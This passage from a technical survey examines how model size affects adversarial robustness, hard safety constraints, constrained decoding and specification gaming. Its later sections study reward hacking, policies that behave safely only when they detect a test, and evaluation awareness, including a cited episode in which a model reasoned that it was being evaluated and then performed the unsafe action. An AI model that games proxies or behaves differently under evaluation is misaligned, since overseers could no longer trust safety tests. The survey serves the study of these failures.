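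Language models show a similar pattern. *FLUKE* (2025) altered the wording of mathematics questions for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The sensitivity score for spelling changes fell from 10% for the smallest model to 2% for the two larger ones. The score for negation fell less, from 22% for the smallest model to 17% for the middle one and 18% for the largest.

Results are much less regular when an attacker searches for text that causes an error. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers built from two families of language models, the larger family ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones. For film reviews, it fell from almost 100% on the smallest model to under 20% on the largest. For spam detection,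 it rose as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Size made no clear difference in a task that compared the lengths of words.

Larger reward models, which score other models' responses, are not reliably more robust either. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of them known to have had adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

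*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable trend across 21 language models. Its attack mislabels some of the examples in a prompt, and models with greater capacity tolerated more wrong labels. However, models that scored below 70% with correctly labelled examples had almost no robustness, whatever their capacity.

Greater size can also increase the compute an attack needs without preventing the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute needed to make half of all attacks succeed against Qwen2.5 models. Attacks that optimise a prompt using the model's internal calculations needed 20 times as much compute against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion one. But each step against the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute, so most of the increase is probably due to the compute needed to run it. For attacks based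 on ready-made templates, the required compute rose by a factor of only 2.8, and 94% of them still succeeded within ten attempts.

Public competitions also suggest that size and general capability alone don't make commercial agents robust. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that it was not proportionally more robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to misdirect agents by planting text in material the agents read. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The paper found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability.

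### Training against attacks

Adversarial training has a much clearer effect on robustness than model size does. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of adversarial training cut attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI also made a commercial model, GPT-5.6, steadily more robust by training it on attacks generated by another model.

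Larger models learned from fewer attacked examples, though each example took more compute to produce and train on. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the spam data from Howe and colleagues under a preregistered plan. The compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of model parameters (95% confidence interval for the exponent, 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute for its defence. Pretraining compute grew in proportion to N, so defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

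This is some of the best evidence that scale makes a robustness target easier to reach, but the training recipe also changed with size. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale warns that this probably overstated the compute the small models needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

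The type of attack used in training mattered more than size. When Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers only on a weak attack that adds random text, no model reached the 10% target against the strong attack. They also trained classifiers on the strong attack, with the hostile text at the end of the prompt. Larger models were then more robust when the text appeared slightly earlier, but the training did not reliably protect models of any size when it came at the beginning.

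The benefit of extra computation at the time of use also seems to depend on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied models that process both images and text. When an attacker could make large changes to an image, extra computation added little robustness to models with only light adversarial training. It did help these models when the permitted changes were small, and it even helped models with no adversarial training.

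### Whether defence can outpace attack

At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker had the advantage. If both sides doubled their compute, attack success rose. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute an attacker needs grows as the square root of the defender's. A defender who uses four times as much compute for training then only doubles the compute needed for an attack.

The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack. They are extrapolating from small classifiers facing known attacks, and a new type of attack shifted the balance back towards the attacker. The comparison also held attack success at 2%, and a single successful attack violates a constraint that must hold on every input.

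## Guarantees that come from design and not from size

Adversarial training made attacks rarer without ruling them out. For a language model, this follows from the way it turns scores into probabilities. At each step, the network gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and the *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential is never zero, so every token with a finite score has a positive probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that models even give some probability to token sequences that their own tokenizer would never produce.

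Suppose a model can give only three responses, with scores of 2, 1.5 and −3, and the third is forbidden.

| Forbidden response | Probability of first | Probability of second | Probability of forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of −3 | 0.620 | 0.376 | 0.004 |
| Score lowered to −12 by training | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.0000005 |
| Removed from the options | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 |

At a score of −12, a billion responses would still include about 500 forbidden ones. A larger network might push the score lower, but any finite score leaves the probability above zero. Removing the option makes its probability exactly zero and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged.

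A limit on average harm allows a tiny probability of harm, so this argument matters only for constraints that must always hold. Developers also often sample from just the most probable tokens, which gives the rest a probability of exactly zero. But this rule removes tokens only because they score low, so an attacker can bring back a forbidden token by finding a prompt that raises its score. *Sparsemax*, a replacement for softmax from *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016), has the same weakness. It picks the list of probabilities closest to the scores, which here is 0.75, 0.25 and, for the forbidden response, 0. If a prompt raises the forbidden response's score to 1.5, its probability becomes 0.17.

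### Output layers that stay within the limits

Softmax guarantees by design that its outputs sum to one, however small or badly trained the network is. Researchers have extended this idea to safety limits on numerical outputs, such as a robot's speed and steering.

An ordinary network can only get close to such limits. Kratsios, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *Universal Approximation Under Constraints is Possible with Transformers* that the usual approximation theorems guarantee that a network's output is within some ε of the permitted set, but not that it is inside. If the best speed is exactly the limit of 1 metre per second, a network accurate to 0.01 may output 1.01, though adding neurons reduces the excess.

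Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, add a final layer that moves any forbidden output to a permitted one. It handles constraints of the form

$$b^l(x)\le A(x)\,y\le b^u(x),$$

where y is the output for input x. Each row of the matrix A(x) defines a weighted sum of the outputs, which must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The weights and limits can change with the input, but the constraints must be linear in the output. Every input must have at least one permitted output, and the rows must be linearly independent, so there cannot be more rows than outputs.

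If the network's raw output is f, the layer returns

$$y=f+A^{+}\big[\max(b^l-Af,\,0)-\max(Af-b^u,\,0)\big].$$

The bracket measures how far each weighted sum lies outside its limits, and the pseudoinverse A⁺ converts that into a change in the outputs. Sums outside the limits move exactly to the nearest limit, and the others keep their values. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second and the raw output is (3, 5), the layer returns (4, 4).

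Min and Azizan prove that the layer doesn't reduce expressiveness. If the original networks can approximate every function in some family, networks with the layer can approximate every function in that family that satisfies the constraints. This is because a raw output within ε of a permitted target can violate the constraints only slightly, so the correction is small. The final error is at most (1 + κ)ε, where κ is the largest value of ‖A⁺‖‖A‖ over the inputs. The constant κ is large when two constraints are nearly parallel.

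Extra neurons reduce ε and therefore the loss in performance, but the violation is zero whatever ε is. Even a network that outputs the same number for every input would satisfy the constraints if it had this layer. With Lagrangian training, by contrast, the violation depended on how rich the class was.

Min and Azizan compared HardNet with networks of the same size trained with a penalty on violations. Lower losses are better.

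| Task | Loss with penalty | Largest violation with penalty | Loss with HardNet | Largest violation with HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a curve that must avoid certain regions | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Solve optimisation problems with 100 variables | −13.13 | 0.4 | −14.10 | 0 |
| Steer a robot past obstacles | 480 | 6.92 | 519 | 0 |

HardNet's large advantage on the first task is partly due to the test, which ran from −2 to 2 while the training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, so the constraints gave HardNet information about a region without data. On the second task, HardNet came within about 1% of a conventional solver's result in less than a hundredth of the time. Satisfying the constraints exactly made the robot's objective value 8% worse. The penalty-trained robot also seemed to avoid the obstacles in the plotted runs, because the constraint was stricter than avoiding a collision.

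### More constraints and more complicated shapes

HardNet fails when there are too many constraints for its formula. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its layer projects the raw output onto the boundaries of many subsets of the constraints and keeps the nearest result that satisfies every constraint. With 20 constraints there can be over a million subsets. On a set of 1,000 test problems, HardNet violated almost every equality constraint and CAffNet violated none. However, CAffNet took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 for HardNet.

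Two versions of CAffNet with similar numbers of parameters had no violations on these problems. The version using an ordinary network had an average loss of −0.34 and the one using a transformer −0.16, compared with −0.35 for the solver. Results varied widely between the five runs, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the same guarantee doesn't ensure the same performance. When Zhao and colleagues added the layer to a robot's network only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

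Other layers handle curved limits if the permitted set is convex, meaning that averages of permitted outputs are also permitted. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proves an approximation theorem for such sets, and *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) does so for models that predict a probability distribution. *Pinet* (2025) describes its layer as introducing no trade-off between required and desired behaviour. This is true of training, because developers no longer have to choose a penalty weight, but the constraint itself can still reduce performance, as it did for HardNet's robot.

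Many safety constraints are not convex. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through it. Kratsios and colleagues solve this problem in theory with a transformer whose last layer stores a list of permitted points. If the permitted set is convex, the model outputs a weighted average of these points. Otherwise, it draws one at random, using the weights as probabilities. Every draw is permitted, and with enough points the draws can come as close to the best choice as desired. In a region with an area of 1, it takes more than 120 stored points to have one within 0.05 of every location, and more than 12,000 to have one within 0.005. Here too, size improves accuracy but does not affect feasibility. Min and Azizan point out that this work gives no method for training such a model.

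*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) gives a practical method for sets made of several convex pieces with flat sides. A second network estimates which piece is nearest to the raw output, and a projection layer moves the output there. If the estimate is wrong, the output lands in a more distant piece, which is still safe. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles general curved constraints. It repeatedly replaces each constraint with a straight-line approximation and takes a cautious step towards satisfying it. Under certain conditions, the squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. If each step halved the squared violation, 20 steps would reduce it by a factor of about a million, but no finite number of steps would be certain to remove it.

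### Constrained decoding

For text, the usual method is *constrained decoding*. Suppose the output must be JSON, a data format that programs can read. A formal grammar specifies which strings are valid. Before each token is chosen, software uses the grammar to find the tokens that could come next in a valid string, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. This is the same operation as removing the forbidden response in the example above.

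Any output the model completes this way is valid, but it may not complete one. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models sometimes repeat themselves forever, and that smaller ones do so more often. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, constrained decoding guarantees responses in the required format, with exceptions including responses cut off by a length limit and safety refusals, which take priority over the format.

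Masking also changes the probabilities of the valid outputs. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and the grammar says that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, after which only 00000 is possible, so that string gets a probability of 1/2. Generating whole strings and discarding the invalid ones would give the right probabilities, but if only one string in a million were valid, each valid string would take about a million attempts.

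Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gives to valid tokens. If α is 0.01, the distortion is 4.6, and if α is 0.99, it is 0.01. Enforcing a format by masking therefore causes little distortion in a model that has learned the format well.

### Whether larger models pay less for a valid format

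Masking makes some small models much less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple reasoning tasks. Compared with only asking for JSON, masking raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, a model filling in calendar requests always produced valid outputs, with or without masking, but masking cut the share of correct requests from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as booking 180 minutes when the user had asked for 30.

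Reddy and colleagues tested six models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the model wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the formatted answer under masking.

| Parameters (billions) | No format | Format requested | Format enforced by masking | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
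| 1.5 | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7 | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Compared with just requesting the format, masking caused a loss of 26 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and 23 at 14 billion, and the loss did not shrink steadily with size. Reddy and colleagues attribute it to distorted probabilities. Another likely cause is that the format in their example has room only for a final answer, so a masked model cannot work through the problem first. A better model may lose just as much because it has more to gain from working through the problem. Ray's calendar result needs a different explanation, since the model wrote the same kind of object with and without masking.

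Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found a much smaller effect. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. With masking, the total loss was 8.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 8.0 for the 32-billion version. For Olmo 3, it was 6.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.3 at 32 billion. Two commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better with enforced JSON than with free text. GPT-5.4-nano also handled JSON well, but an XML grammar cut its accuracy on mathematics by 59 points.

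So a model can follow a required format without losing performance, and larger models in the same family sometimes lose less. Reddy and colleagues show that size alone does not ensure this. Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format helped at every size they tested. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) shows that masking removes errors of form in small models but leaves a gap in meaning that depends on the model's size.

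### Constraints that are hard to check

All these methods need a test that distinguishes permitted outputs from forbidden ones. For some precisely defined rules, no such test exists. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite string, such a filter exists only if the rule is *decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a string breaks it. A softmax model with no length limit could produce any string, since all its probabilities are positive.

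A filter can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete a user's files. For any computation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the files. That program deletes the files only if the computation finishes, so a perfect filter could be used to determine whether any computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A filter that blocks every harmful program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

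This theorem is less restrictive in practice than it may seem. Real models have length limits, so they handle only finitely many strings. A perfect filter for a finite set exists in principle, though there is no general way to build it. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter makes mistakes.

Developers can control a program's actions instead of predicting them. Amer and colleagues show that software able to see and stop every action before it happens can prevent every deletion without blocking any harmless program. The same approach could keep an agent within a spending limit. It works less well when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action, such as sending a message.

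"Do not deceive" and "do no harm" have a more basic problem, because nobody has defined the set of outputs they forbid. The sentence "Your test results are normal" is true for one patient and false for another, so no list of banned strings could capture deception. Amer and colleagues point out that even their impossibility results cannot apply to deception until someone specifies what counts as deception.

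Developers can replace such a rule with a classifier's score and reject every response that scores above a threshold. This enforces the written constraint exactly, but the guarantee covers only the score, which can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues likewise note that CAffNet's guarantees do not show that the constraints are complete or that the model of the robot is accurate.

Robotics has a partial remedy. Chung and Kousik used a small network to learn which states were safe, checked it against the robot's equations of motion, and corrected it where it was wrong. This method doesn't carry over to a harm classifier, because there are no such equations to check it against.

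## How a richer model can meet the wording and defeat the purpose

A small model may be unable to represent any way of passing a harm classifier except by being harmless. A larger one may also be able to pass with harmful responses that the classifier misses. A poor surrogate measure can be wrong about a model by accident, but in specification gaming, training favours the behaviour that the measure gets wrong.

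The case for expecting more gaming from larger models has three premises:

1. The written constraint permits some behaviour that the intended constraint forbids.
2. A larger model class contains more of this behaviour.
3. Training selects it when it scores better than honest behaviour.

### Four policies under one rule

Suppose developers want the most valuable policy whose measured harm is at most 0. The table lists four policies they might get.

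| Policy | Value | Measured harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 9 or 7 | 0 | 0 |

If the class contains only A and B, A is the only policy that meets the rule, and the actual harm is 0. Once C is added, training returns C because its value is higher than A's. The measured harm is still 0, but the actual harm is now 3. Adding an honest policy D with a value of 9 makes the result safe again, but if D's value is only 7, training still returns C.

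A larger class never lowers the best measured value, but actual harm can move either way, since it plays no part in the selection.

The optimisation theory in the earlier sections cannot be used to detect this problem. With A and B, the dual value is the larger of 5 and 8 − 3λ. It reaches its minimum of 5 when λ is at least 1, so there is no duality gap. With C in the class, the dual value is 8 for every λ, so there is still no gap, and a multiplier of zero is now enough. Developers would see the value rise while the constraint held exactly and seemed not to reduce the value. They would see the same if the class had instead gained a policy with a value of 8 that met the constraint's purpose. A safety margin would not help, because A and C have the same measured harm, so any limit strict enough to exclude C would also exclude A.

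### Where the argument can fail

A measure can usually be gamed because it gives many different behaviours the same score. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a flawed evaluator that cannot tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. Equal scores are harmless, however, if the behaviours that share them are equally acceptable. Some written constraints also limit the real objective directly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) derives an identity for a small simulated task that turns a hard cap on a cost signal into a guaranteed bound on true performance for every policy that respects the cap, however expressive it is.

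Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that complex tasks always leave a gap between what an evaluation rewards and what developers want. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several kinds of quality, and the evaluation rewards only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unrewarded kinds than the developers would want, and usually puts in less. They also expect the gap to widen as agents gain tools, because developers have to check how the tools interact. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. Developers who could run five checks per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and at most 10% with 100.

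The proof assumes that some kinds of quality earn no reward. Wang and Huang defend this by arguing that a single overall score can control only one kind of quality. That does not follow, because a single score that weighted every kind as the developers do would cause no distortion. But nobody knows how to build such a score for most tasks.

The premise about larger classes is true in a weak sense, because a class that includes a smaller one includes all of its gaming policies and perhaps more. But it may also include more honest policies, and training returns only the policy that scores best. The result depends on whether the class becomes rich enough for C before it becomes rich enough for a better D. Gaming sometimes takes very little capacity. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models with less capacity relied more heavily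 on simple features such as response length. Where a simple trick already works for a small model, a larger one may do better by actually improving its answers.

Training may also fail to find C, especially if it starts from a well-behaved model and penalises large changes. But if C is much easier to find than D, training may stop at C even though D would score higher.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version of the problem. They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if the class contains two policies, π and π′, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders:

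$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total rewards under the two reward functions. The definition covers constraints once the Lagrangian has incorporated them into the reward. With a weight of 2 on harm, the four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Proxy: value − 2 × measured harm | True reward: value − 2 × actual harm |
|---|---|---|
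| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 2 |
| D (value 9) | 9 | 9 |

With only A and B, the two rewards agree. Adding C makes the proxy hackable, because the proxy ranks C above A while the true reward ranks A above C. Adding D does not change this, even though D scores highest on both rewards. Expanding a class keeps every pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, so greater expressiveness can create hackability but never remove it.

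Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a house-cleaning robot. The owner values three rooms equally, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, there are eight possible policies, and the proxy and true rewards never rank two of them in opposite orders. This changes if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Suppose policy P always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, while policy Q always cleans only the attic. P scores 0.9 on the proxy reward and 1.9 on the true reward, while Q scores 1 on both. Q ranks higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward, so a proxy that was safe for the original eight policies is hackable in the richer class.

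The main theorem shows that this is almost unavoidable. A policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, a fact also used in the proof that constrained decision problems have no duality gap. Suppose the class contains every small adjustment of at least one policy. Then, unless the two rewards rise fastest in exactly the same direction, some adjustment raises one and lowers the other. So if neither reward is constant and the pair is unhackable, the two must rank all policies identically. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It still holds if developers consider only policies that score close to the best possible, or only nearly deterministic policies.

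Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of policies, every true reward has at least one proxy that is unhackable, not constant, and not equivalent to that reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem establishes only that such a proxy exists, so it gives developers no reason to think that their own cost model is one.

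Neither result describes a language model well. As the earlier count of arbitrary responses showed, even a network with billions of parameters can reach only a set of policies with no volume in the space of all possible policies. A similar argument applies to the parameters, though. If the gradients of the two rewards point in different directions, some small update raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Ruling this out in a network with a thousand parameters would require the gradients to match in a thousand components. Hackability is therefore close to certain even for small networks, so it cannot explain why a large model might game the proxy more than a medium-sized one.

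Skalse and colleagues warn that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition may be too strict. It can label a proxy and true reward as a hackable pair because of complicated behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward, which training is unlikely to find and which would do no harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing a pair is hackable does not show whether the trained policy is good, bad or catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the trained policy with a base policy and counts hacking only if the true reward has fallen. With A as the base policy, training that ends at C is hacking and training that ends at D is not.

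### What happens to the things a score leaves out

A different theorem does predict harm, but under stronger assumptions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a world where people value several attributes but a score depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.

Suppose an assistant has two attributes, helpfulness h and privacy p, and limited resources mean that h + p ≤ 0. The users' true utility is −e⁻ʰ − e⁻ᵖ, so each further gain in an attribute matters less and each further loss matters more. The score measures only helpfulness.

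| Helpfulness | Privacy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

If the assistant starts in the first row, raising the score helps users at first, but beyond the second row each further increase makes them worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at some point, every attribute that the score omits ends up at its lowest possible value. They also give the exact condition under which true utility is sure to end up below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. They assume that both true utility and resource use rise with every attribute.

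The outcome for users depends strongly on how low the omitted attribute can go. In the example, users end up no worse off than they began if privacy cannot fall below −1, but they lose heavily if it can fall to −3.

This model doesn't include a network, because the theorem assumes an agent that raises the score as high as possible. Network size matters only because it affects how far the agent can raise the score. An assistant too weak to raise helpfulness above 0 would stop at the best outcome for users, and a stronger one would go past it.

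The paper also shows how a constraint can solve the problem. If the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, and the score reflects users' true preferences with those attributes fixed, any gain in the score is a real gain. But developers would have to constrain attributes they did not think to include in the score. The constraint can also block useful trade-offs, and in the example it would keep the assistant in the first row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that developers can reach the best outcome by updating the score repeatedly while the agent leaves everything outside the current score unchanged. The proof requires diminishing returns and people who can see how the attributes are changing.

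### Early experiments with model size

In 2022, two groups varied model size directly and got different results. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents from scratch in four simulated environments with nine flawed proxy rewards. They varied the parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell with size | Sudden fall |
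|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic policy | Health costs penalised too little | No | No |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Movement penalised too little | No | No |
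| Atari game | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. It fell in four of the five where the proxy changed what the score covered, and in one of the four where the proxy gave a goal too little weight. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the theorem on omitted attributes.

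The clearest case involved cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. The strategy changed abruptly as the networks grew, and Pan and colleagues warn that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the change.

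Whether some of the other results count as failures depends on how one defines the true objective. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they define the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money. Another patient might prefer the larger network's treatment.

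In the game where the proxy rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks steered better, survived longer, and so collected more points. Playing well was also the best way to raise the proxy here, as with policy D. Some agents, though, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely.

Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. Finer control over the cars lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same. With the Atari proxy that penalised movement too little, the true reward did not drop as networks grew, but it did drop with longer training, after an initial rise. Model size is therefore only one cause of gaming.

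Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that already had general training. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate it, and the researchers then optimised responses against these imitations. The simplest method was to sample n responses and keep the one the imitation scored highest. The true score then followed

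$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constant α gives the initial benefit of optimisation, and β determines how quickly gaming cancels it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Halving β doubles the peak and the distance at which it occurs. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

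Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before the true score fell. More training data for the reward model also helped. The size of the policy made almost no difference to gaming. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true score at almost the same distance, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better.

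The two studies may be compatible. The smallest networks in the traffic task could represent only crude driving strategies, so making them larger gave them new ones. Both language models could probably already write the kinds of response that fooled the reward model. The larger was also only five times the size of the smaller, and Gao and colleagues list testing just two policy sizes as a limitation. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might break down in models that could.

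Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies of four sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories that a judge model would prefer. A separate judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the reference ratings. When the training judge gave its verdict immediately, larger policies received higher reference ratings. When it reasoned first, the 8-billion policy's reference ratings reached the highest peak but began to fall after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion policy's ratings peaked at around step 320, and those of the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training, at about step 460. This pattern is consistent with larger policies finding a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues stress that they have not identified the cause.

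A better measure did help. For a policy with 4 billion parameters and a judge that answered immediately, enlarging the judge from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating given by the reference judge from 1488 to 1719. But even the reference judge may have missed some gaming, since 94% of the stories in one highly rated set began with the same line.

None of these experiments trained a policy under an explicit constraint. They are still relevant to constraints because Lagrangian training also rewards a model for a low measured cost, which the model can game like any other score.

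### Behaviour that depends on the test

Policy C could tell tests apart from ordinary use, behaving like A on test prompts and like B on all others. If 1% of prompts are tests, its average value is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.97. Its measured harm is exactly 0, because developers measure harm only on the tests. On the other 99% of prompts, the actual harm is 3.

This policy is a splice of A and B, like those in the duality proof for non-convex losses. A class rich enough for that proof therefore also contains policies that are safe on tests and harmful elsewhere. If the class were too limited to separate test prompts from other prompts, its policies would have to behave similarly on both.

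The policy has to separate tests from ordinary prompts very accurately. If it misclassified 1% of tests as ordinary prompts, its measured harm would be 0.03 and it would break the rule. A larger network can represent a more accurate detector, so in this case greater expressiveness makes the written constraint easier to satisfy exactly without making the model safer. Memorising safe answers to the test prompts would have the same effect, even if the network had no concept of a test.

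More tests of the same kind would not expose the policy, since it behaves exactly like A on all of them. A long run without a failure shows that the true failure rate is low only if the prompts are a random sample of ordinary use, and here the true rate is 99%. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a version of this for programs that must always return an answer. For any finite set of tested inputs, there is a program that answers promptly on all of them and runs forever on some other input.

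Random testing has a similar weakness when harmful behaviour depends on a rare hidden feature of the prompt. If one test prompt in 10,000 has the feature, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that evaluators who see only the model's outputs cannot reliably estimate its risk in use when the feature is expected to appear about once or less in the whole test. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not remove this limit, but examining the model's internals can.

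Current models show weaker forms of test-dependent behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models recognised tests better than chance. The best had an AUC of 0.714, far from the accuracy policy C needs. Presenting a request as hypothetical lowered the outright refusal rate by 5.8 percentage points. On a set of harmful requests, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant effect of framing, compared with about seven expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers attribute the ability to detect tests mainly to training.

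A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it is under evaluation, or badly because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026). In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, 24% of the episodes in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning mentioned a possible test were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes. This does not prove that suspicion made the model more cautious, because the more obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to an evaluation, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it.

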